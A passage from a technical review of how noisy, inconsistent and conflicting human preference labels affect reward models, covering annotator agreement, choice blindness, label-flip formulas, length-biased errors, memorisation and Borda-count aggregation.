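Christiano and colleagues, working with robots and games, found people more consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for comparisons. Their participants compared answers directly and also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. Two people agreed on 59% of the direct comparisons (kappa 0.40) and 54% of the preferences derived from ratings (kappa 0.38). Ties probably explain most of this small gap, since two answers can easily get the same rating. If ties count as compatible,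 agreement is slightly higher for the ratings, at 86% against 81%.

### What people disagree about

Most preference datasets give only one combined label per pair, which hides disagreement between annotators. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset that *HelpSteer2-Preference* complements, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. Its annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers took the difference between each annotator's two scores as that person's preference.

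A pair counts as diverging if people disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Some people strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

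The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of the pairs, respectively, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, which could reasonably be read in two ways. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Factual errors and similar faults contributed to only 14% and 24%.

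Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the people who made the choices. Three of the researchers independently labeled the same pairs and agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Disagreement over answers of different lengths could also come from carelessness. One person may want a detailed answer, while another picks the longer one because it looks thorough and checking it would take time.

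### The same person, asked twice

Having the same person judge a pair twice removes differences in taste between people, but few preference datasets include repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes some in its study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

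When people judged the same answers a second time, they preferred the same one in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They chose it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) if they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the stronger ones.

A repeat rate can be turned into an error rate with an assumption. Suppose the person has one true preference on every pair, and each answer reverses it with probability ε, independently of the other answer. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

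chance of a match = (1 − ε)² + ε².

If a person's two answers agree 68% of the time, then 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.32, so the error rate ε is 0.2. Both answers are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and exactly one is wrong the remaining 32% of the time. So a person who contradicts themselves on about a third of repeats may be giving the wrong answer only a fifth of the time. The same formula gives an error rate of 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones.

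A reward model's pairwise accuracy can be higher than the rate at which human labels agree with each other. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, two labels for the same pair match only 68% of the time, but a perfect reward model matches 80% of the labels.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent answers in the same data need not be errors. If a person picks one answer 80% of the time, the two answers' scores differ by log 4, or about 1.4, and the model predicts some inconsistency at that gap. With a constant flip rate, people would repeat slight and strong preferences equally often, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts more consistency when the gap is larger. The results point towards Bradley–Terry, but with so few comparisons, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

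The overall rate is uncertain too. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 57% to 77%, which corresponds to error rates between 31% and 13%. The true uncertainty is larger because all the comparisons came from ten people. The rating scale also had a midpoint, "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals. But the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, and people were judging answers to their own questions. Both probably made the choices easier than a hired labeler's usual work.

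In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same group judged the same pairs both by rating and by direct comparison. People's choices matched their own ratings 60% of the time, while two different people making direct comparisons agreed 59% of the time. The difference in kappa was larger (0.50 against 0.40). A change of format is a harder test of consistency than an exact repeat, but a substantial part of the disagreement between people probably still comes from inconsistency within each person.

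### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Repeating a question only reveals errors that change from one occasion to the next. If a labeler believes a false claim in one of the answers, they will probably believe it again three days later, and the two labels will match. The formula also gives the same 68% match rate for error rates of 20% and 80%, so the match rate alone can't show whether the labels are mostly right or mostly wrong.

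Persistent errors can even make a labeler look more accurate. Suppose a person is always wrong on 15% of pairs, perhaps because they always choose the longer answer in those pairs, and errs at random 20% of the time on the rest. If they label every pair twice, their answers will match on all of the first group and on 68% of the second, for a repeat rate of about 73%. The formula would estimate their error rate at 16%, but they are actually wrong on 32% of pairs.

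People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and later rated some of the same pairs with the order reversed. Each person's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between people on overall similarity was much weaker, at 0.373 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although these were judgments of similarity, not preference, they show that people can apply different standards quite steadily, and that asking each person the same question again wouldn't reveal the difference.

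### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed the person only the selected answer on a new page and asked them to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four.

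One person chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The page then showed them the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because the swaps came after people chose, when a real dataset would already have recorded the correct label. People may also have had a good reason for their choice and then trusted what the page showed, or not bothered to complain. Their explanations partly support this possibility. Wu's analysis, in which language models did most of the classification, traced 34.5% of the explanations to the answer the person had originally chosen and 21% to the swapped one. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either.

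The experiment shows that people are poor at checking whether they made a choice attributed to them, at least when they can no longer see both answers. Labelers might therefore not notice if a software bug reversed their labels. Written explanations are also weak evidence that a label reflects a considered preference, because people readily explain choices they didn't make. The experiment did not test whether the original choices were stable. That would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

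The participants' ordinary choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. If both sets of choices had the same rate of independent errors, that rate would be about a third. The same calculation gives 24% for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, who agreed 63% of the time. Wu infers from the 63% agreement that 10–15% of the labels are noisy, and uses this as the baseline for a separate experiment on corrupted training labels. That estimate looks too low, because if the crowdworkers erred so rarely, the researchers would have had to err about a third of the time. But all these calculations assume that every pair has a right answer, so they count differences in taste as errors.

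### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on two ideas from the social sciences to argue that some labels may not reflect a preference at all. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they gave when asked again. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It can change with the wording, as when people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

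Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed the greeting as a non-attitude, because there is little in it to have an opinion about, and the reply about West as a constructed preference, because it might seem either balanced or evasive. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent confusion and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

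These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. They estimate that 20% to 55% of similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent, depending on which pairs they count. The categories also depend on how the researchers interpreted the content. For example, very different scores for a greeting might come from someone moving a slider carelessly because nothing was at stake.

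Their other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, mostly borderline cases, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

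One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request to boost the reactor's output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those ratings are hard to defend, but the raters as a group also gave the first version about 15 points more than the second, so some of them may have seen a real difference.

The researchers found that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but this result depends heavily on what counts as inconsistent. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. A careful rater who separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme could therefore score as inconsistent, and the measure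 can't distinguish that rater from someone who would rate the same prompt differently on another day.

The size of the effect is also unclear. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (only 11%) with panels from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 with panels from the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7%. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency favors stricter raters. That is a good reason to be careful with such filters, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are the genuine ones.

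These problems may be smaller when people compare two concrete answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The Bradley–Terry model can also represent a person who has no preference and picks at random, by giving both answers equal scores. Choices that depend on irrelevant features such as wording or order are harder to deal with, because their effects average out only if those features vary at random. The effect of order was small in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. People preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%, and part of that difference may be because better models wrote more of the second answers.

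### Cycles

A judge's choices are incoherent if they form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models do this when acting as judges. Each model compared every pair among four answers to the same prompt. The choices contained a cycle for between 5% and 9% of prompts (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). Deciding each of the six comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, because 40 of the 64 possible outcomes contain one.

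A low rate of cycles doesn't mean a judge is accurate. A bias towards long answers creates no cycles, and neither does an error that swaps two neighbors in the ranking. If a judge had one true ranking and flipped each choice independently at a constant rate, a flip rate of 2–3% would explain the observed cycles. The 20% flip rate implied by the repeated human choices would produce cycles in about 43% of prompts. People would probably produce fewer, because they mostly flip close pairs, where a flip is less likely to create a cycle.

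The usual datasets of human preferences can't show whether people's choices form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many have only two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's labelers judged more answers per prompt, but they ranked them from best to worst, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

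## What wrong labels do to the fitted reward

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some choices that favor the lower-scoring item, and these can be very common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used gold reward models to simulate choices between summaries and between chatbot answers, with varying amounts of randomness. Its figures imply that, at the standard Bradley–Terry setting, the item with the lower gold score is chosen in a little over 20% of summary comparisons and just under 30% of chatbot comparisons.

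A flip is an error on top of this randomness. The dataset records the reverse of the person's choice because a labeler clicked the wrong button or a software bug swapped the two answers. The difference is clearest on easy pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse item wins 0.25% of the time at a score gap of 6. If one label in ten is also flipped, the worse item is recorded as the winner 10.2% of the time. The standard loss has no term for flips, so training can only fit these extra wins by shrinking the score gap.

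### The flip formula

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being a flip. The dataset then records a win for the first item in two cases. Either the person prefers it and the label is correct, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the person prefers the other item and the label is a flip, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives

observed probability = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

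With enough labels and flexible scores, minimising cross-entropy makes the model match the observed frequencies, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of this probability instead of Δ. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for DPO. Flips move each fitted probability towards one half, reducing its distance from one half by a fraction 2ε.

| Flip rate ε | Fitted gap if the true gap is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 4 | Largest possible gap |
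|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

As long as ε is below one half, the better item still wins most of its comparisons with the worse one, so the fitted gap has the right sign. At one half the labels contain no information, and above one half the preferences reverse. Very small gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and larger gaps shrink proportionally more. No gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), because even an item that should always lose wins a share ε of its comparisons.

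Suppose people prefer bear story A to story B nine times in ten, and B to C nine times in ten. Each pair then has a reward gap of 2.20, so the gap between A and C is 4.39 and A should beat C 98.8% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.1, these frequencies in the dataset fall to 82% for each of the first two pairs and 89% for A against C. The corresponding log-odds are 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. No set of scores can reproduce all three frequencies, because the first two log-odds add up to 3.03 before rounding, not 2.09. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit has gaps of 1.28, 1.28 and 2.56. It predicts 78% for the neighboring pairs, which is too low, and 93% for A against C, which is too high.

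Rescaling the scores can't undo the effect of flips. Multiplying the observed log-odds by 1.45 would restore the two smaller gaps to 2.20, but it would raise the third only from 2.09 to 3.03. Rescaling does correct for inattention that shrinks all log-odds by the same factor.

The distortion can even put items in the wrong order if nobody has compared them directly. Suppose four stories W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and labelers compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. At a flip rate of 0.1, the fitted gap between W and Z is 2.18. The other two gaps are 1.42 each, which places X 2.83 above Z. X then scores higher than W, although its true score is two points lower. Reward models also connect pairs through shared features, but they could make similar mistakes because flipped labels shrink one large gap by a greater proportion than several modest gaps.

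### Why accuracy hides the damage

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which item scores higher, so it doesn't change when the gaps between scores shrink. If labels flip at a constant rate below one half and a flexible model has unlimited labels for every pair, its accuracy on correctly labeled pairs doesn't fall.

With a limited number of labels, flips also make it harder to learn which item is better. On a close pair, a flip rate of ε multiplies the better item's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, while the random error in the measured lead stays about the same. That error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same certainty takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. It is even larger on clear pairs. Moderate flip rates therefore act like a smaller dataset, and reward models often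 lose little accuracy when their dataset shrinks somewhat.

A test in *PaTaRM* (2025) fits this pattern, although it used a language model trained to name the better answer instead of a network that outputs a score. For most of training, the model with 20% label noise was less accurate on RewardBench than one trained on the original labels, but it caught up and reached 87%. With 50% noise, accuracy fell to chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded preferences also tolerated much noise, averaging 76% accuracy on RewardBench with half the labels arbitrary, compared with 84% with the original labels.

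Labels carry less information when pairs are nearly even, even if no one reverses them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which 10% to 80% of pairs were nearly even, with the first item's chance of winning set to a random value between 40% and 60%. As the share of these pairs grew, choosing actions by the fitted scores lost more true reward, under both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

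Flips in the held-out labels also make reward models look more alike than they are. If a reward model ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly and the test labels have an independent flip rate ε, its measured accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With 20% flips, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68% and one with 70% scores 62%, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten.

Gao and colleagues studied how noisy labels affect a language model trained on them. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from a 770-million-parameter model and grouped them into four pairs. Three simulated judges labeled the pairs. One flipped a fixed share of labels at random, another chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the third added a normally distributed error to each gold score before picking the higher, as in Thurstone's model. The researchers trained the language model on the labels with DPO and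 measured its win rate, the share of prompts for which its answer had a higher gold score than the original model's.

Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This acceleration is expected from the flip formula, because the number of labels needed rises steeply as the noise rate nears one half. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than the original.

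At the same noise rate, the three judges caused similar harm, but they may still have led to different fitted rewards. More Bradley–Terry randomness shrinks all reward gaps by the same factor, whereas constant flips shrink large gaps most. Win rate, like accuracy, depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can miss this difference. Liang and colleagues later developed a training method that lost at most 4% in win rate with 40% of labels flipped, so the steep decline seen with ordinary DPO doesn't apply to every way of learning from preferences.

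Real datasets are hard to place on this curve. Gao and colleagues cite noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers, but these rates measure disagreement with a reference judgment, which includes ordinary randomness and differences in taste as well as wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%, and was 39% for Anthropic's dataset.

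That 39% probably overstates the flip rate. The analysis covered 321,600 samples from Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it seems to have judged each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a better one could then be counted as a labeling error.

### Training on swapped labels

In an experiment separate from the choice-blindness study, Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs to test directly how flips affect reward models. He then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), with the standard loss for one pass over the data. He used five random seeds per condition for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

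The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the recorded winners minus that of the losers. Wu fitted a smooth curve to the results and estimated that the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less at first.

| Swapped labels | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the model trained on original labels |
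|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | not stated |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance | 44% |

Swapping 10% of the labels hardly changed accuracy, because the model went from right to wrong on about 6% of test pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. The swaps may not account for all of these changes, since two models trained on identical labels with different seeds would also disagree on some close pairs.

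Statistical tests on several models per condition could detect when even 10% of the labels were swapped, but the tests require a comparison model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers rarely have.

The flip formula predicts much of this. Margins should shrink well before accuracy drops sharply, and both should lose all signal when 50% of labels are swapped. The formula also predicts that models become less confident without becoming confidently wrong. In Wu's tests, the share of confident correct predictions fell from 39% to almost zero as the swap rate rose to 50%, while the share of confident wrong predictions did not increase.

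The formula fits DeBERTa's halving point but not Gemma's. It shrinks every gap to at most 1 − 2ε of its original size, so the average margin should halve by 25% swaps at the latest. DeBERTa's margin halves at 16.3%, which is what the formula gives for a true gap of about 2.7, but Gemma's doesn't halve until 32.6%. Errors already present in Anthropic's labels can't explain Gemma's result, because the formula holds equally well if the starting point is the dataset's original win frequency instead of the true preference.

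Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but the formula applies to a flexible model of any size. Another possible explanation is that training ended after one pass over the data, before Gemma's scores had settled. Many common training algorithms rescale their updates, so weaker signals don't slow early learning proportionally. The halving point comes from a curve fitted to only five swap rates.

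The formula also doesn't explain why the correlation between scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Length is easy to learn, so models may still learn it when the labels are too noisy for them to learn subtler distinctions. Even the models trained with 50% of the labels swapped tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Their scores were almost equal, but small differences from the network's initial weights or from chance patterns in training can still determine the ranking.

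Wu's most puzzling result comes from two further conditions, in which he swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (easy pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (hard pairs). Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model and changed DeBERTa's order on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the easy pairs changed the order on 23%, about the same as random swaps.

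A simple calculation suggests the opposite. If A beats B 55% of the time, reversing every label only lowers the frequency to 45%. If A wins 95% of the time, reversing them lowers it to 5%, so errors on easy pairs should do far more damage. Wu argues that close pairs account for most of the learning. Correctly labeled close pairs do change the scores more than correctly labeled easy ones, but a wrong label on an easy pair changes them most. The result needs to be replicated before concluding that errors on close pairs are generally the most harmful.

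Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. Selecting with a model trained on the original labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the answers, so the noisy labels must have changed which answers ranked highest as well as narrowing the gaps between their rewards.

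The models trained on swapped labels still gave higher scores for larger N. This would happen with any fixed scoring rule, even a random one, because adding answers to a set can't lower its highest score. A rising reward score during selection therefore doesn't show that the answers are improving.

### Simulated teachers

Researchers in robotics had studied label errors earlier, with simulated teachers whose true reward is known. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with a perfect teacher, who always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and five imperfect ones:

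- The random teacher chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities.
- The mistaken teacher prefers the right clip but flips 10% of the labels.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each moment of a clip only 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end counts most.
- The skipping teacher declines to compare two clips if both are poor.
- The tying teacher marks clips with similar total rewards as equally good.

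The researchers tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, who give wrong labels. Skipped comparisons and ties did little harm, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they worked better than a perfect label for every pair.

The random and mistaken teachers cause different problems. The random teacher behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the difficulty must come from having too few labels or from the rest of the training process. The mistaken teacher picks the better clip 90% of the time, however much better it is. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore log 9 for every pair, and the labels show which clip is better but not by how much.

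*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used B-Pref's teachers to train simulated robots for groups of 12 users with different tastes. On two tasks, standard reward-model training satisfied users less when the labels contained B-Pref's errors than when they were perfect, but on the other two it satisfied them more. Kim and Choi argue that training a policy can be difficult even when the reward model is accurate, which may explain why label quality made so little difference.

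### Errors on similar pairs

A constant flip rate is a strong assumption, because people probably make more mistakes when two items are hard to tell apart. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) use the same flip formula but let ε vary from pair to pair. A pair keeps its correct order if its own flip rate is below one half, even if other pairs have higher rates.

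Errors concentrated on close pairs may distort the scores less than errors spread evenly across all pairs. Suppose a judge knows the true order but errs with probability σ(−Δ/2) when the better item leads by Δ. The judge is then right with probability σ(Δ/2), so every fitted gap is half the true gap. The gap between A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so doubling the scores would correct them completely. The distortion is worse if the judge gets close pairs wrong more often than right, because the fitted order of those pairs then reverses.

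Li and colleagues tested the harsher case on simulated robots by flipping every label on the pairs that the current reward model scored most nearly equal, then compared this with flipping the same number of labels at random. With 30% of labels flipped, HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, earned an average reward of 182 when the errors fell on close pairs and 473 when they were random. On a walking task, the average was higher with errors on close pairs (498) than with random errors (363). Results varied widely across the five runs in each condition, and the learning algorithm tried to filter out wrong labels, so the test partly measured how well its filter worked.

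The same researchers also had AI models compare images from CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, but the agent trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong preference did little to mislead the agent about which positions were good. In a harder robot soccer task, no policy trained on the models' preferences succeeded.

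### Errors tied to length

Errors do more damage if they consistently favor a feature such as brevity than if they are random. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of stories, the longer story wins 750 times, so the fitted value of 100 extra words is log 3, or 1.10. If 150 labels are flipped at random, the longer story wins about 675 times and the fitted value falls to 0.73. If all 150 flips are instead in pairs that the longer story won, the longer story wins only 600 times and the value falls to 0.41. At 250 such flips the value is zero, and beyond that the reward model scores shorter stories higher, although nearly three quarters of the labels may still be correct.

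If longer answers have only a slight advantage, far fewer errors can reverse the fitted preference. When longer answers win 55% of comparisons, the preference reverses if just over 5% of all labels are flipped from the longer answer to the shorter one.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) show how large the effect can be in practice. They used DPO to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons, flipping labels either at random or to favor shorter answers.

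| Flip rate | DPO accuracy with random flips | DPO accuracy with flips favoring shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

At a flip rate of 10%, random errors lowered accuracy by one point, while length-based errors lowered it by almost twelve and left the model barely better than chance. Accuracy does not fall steadily in either column, so small differences between rows probably mean little, but the gap between the columns at 10% is too large to dismiss. The noise rate is therefore a poor guide to the likely damage unless we also know which labels are wrong.

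In this experiment the test labels did not share the bias towards short answers, so accuracy revealed the problem. In an ordinary dataset it usually wouldn't, because the same labelers produce both the training and the test labels.

### Memorised labels

The flip formula describes a network that averages over the labels of many similar pairs, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones. A large network can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. In the extreme case, it would judge a new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, it would get about 20% of even the clearest new pairs wrong, whereas averaging would get almost all of them right.

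Networks often learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. *Planning to Learn* (2026) shows this in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 30% of the training labels wrong. Under cross-entropy, the probability the network gave to the wrong labels fell early in training, then rose until the end as the network memorised them. This is one reason why longer training can make a reward model worse. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data for a second pass. Cohere used a single pass for the main stage of training, then trained on about 350,000 high-quality examples in a second stage.

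Wrong labels would be easier to remove if they always had a higher loss than correct ones, but Liang and colleagues show that this requires a very accurate fit. For example, if people prefer the better answer 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the best-fitting model predicts 54% for the better answer. For two such pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, the flipped label is guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's predictions are within four percentage points of that best fit. Early in training the predictions may not be close enough, and later the network may have memorised the wrong label.

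Memorisation also affects correct labels that break a general pattern. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of two preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the recorded winner, minus the average for the other five models.

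In PRISM, one of the two datasets, many of the most strongly memorised pairs had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models had learned that longer answers usually win, so they had to memorise these exceptions. They also tended to memorise pairs in which the person preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. On pairs they had not seen, they applied the general rules. A network cannot directly tell a good short answer from a labelling mistake, because both contradict the pattern in the other labels.

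Much of the models' memorisation was of pairs with a clear winner. Training on these pairs made the models very confident about them but did little to help them recognise similar cases elsewhere. In PRISM this is partly because the training objective included the size of each person's preference, though the same pattern appeared in the other dataset. The estimates for individual pairs are rough because each pair had only five held-out runs. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models learned quirks of the datasets, such as which language model had written an answer. This would raise accuracy on a held-out set with the same quirks.

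## Disagreement and inconsistency that are not random error

Correct labels outweigh flipped ones if flips are rare enough and the dataset is large enough. But labels can also contradict each other without anyone making a mistake, because people want different things or judge items in ways that don't fit the model's assumptions. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this conflict. Training with cross-entropy still produces scores, but they are a compromise that the developer may not have intended.

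### Sincere votes and the Borda count

Suppose 55% of people rank three stories A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each person always answers according to their ranking. If the developer samples the three pairs equally often and fits the scores with cross-entropy, B gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other stories. B's score is 0.53 above A's, and A's is 0.99 above C's.

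| Pair | People who prefer the first story | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

This happens because training converges only when the gradient for each story's score is zero, which is when the story's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If each pair is compared once, B wins 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 times on average, A wins 1.10 times and C wins 0.45 times. A story's predicted wins rise with its score, so B, which has the most wins, must get the highest score.

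These totals match the result of a Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds in general. If labels are unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally often, and each item's score can be set independently, cross-entropy ranks items by their average probability of being preferred to another item.

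B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. But A would come first if nobody had compared C with anything. The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. A overtakes B once people compare those two more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that this matters when developers alternate between training a policy and collecting comparisons of its new answers. The fitted scores can then change even if nobody's preferences do.

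The Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B, and B would lose a point for each supporter who did. If more than 35% of all voters did this, A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity or the instructions they received. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need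 the money.

Ranking items by their average value across people would avoid this. The cross-entropy fit gives the same ranking if people's deviations from each item's average are independent across items and have the same spread for every item, and if a mild technical condition holds. Advice about the Pell Grant breaks the equal-spread condition because its value varies much more between people than the value of other advice does.

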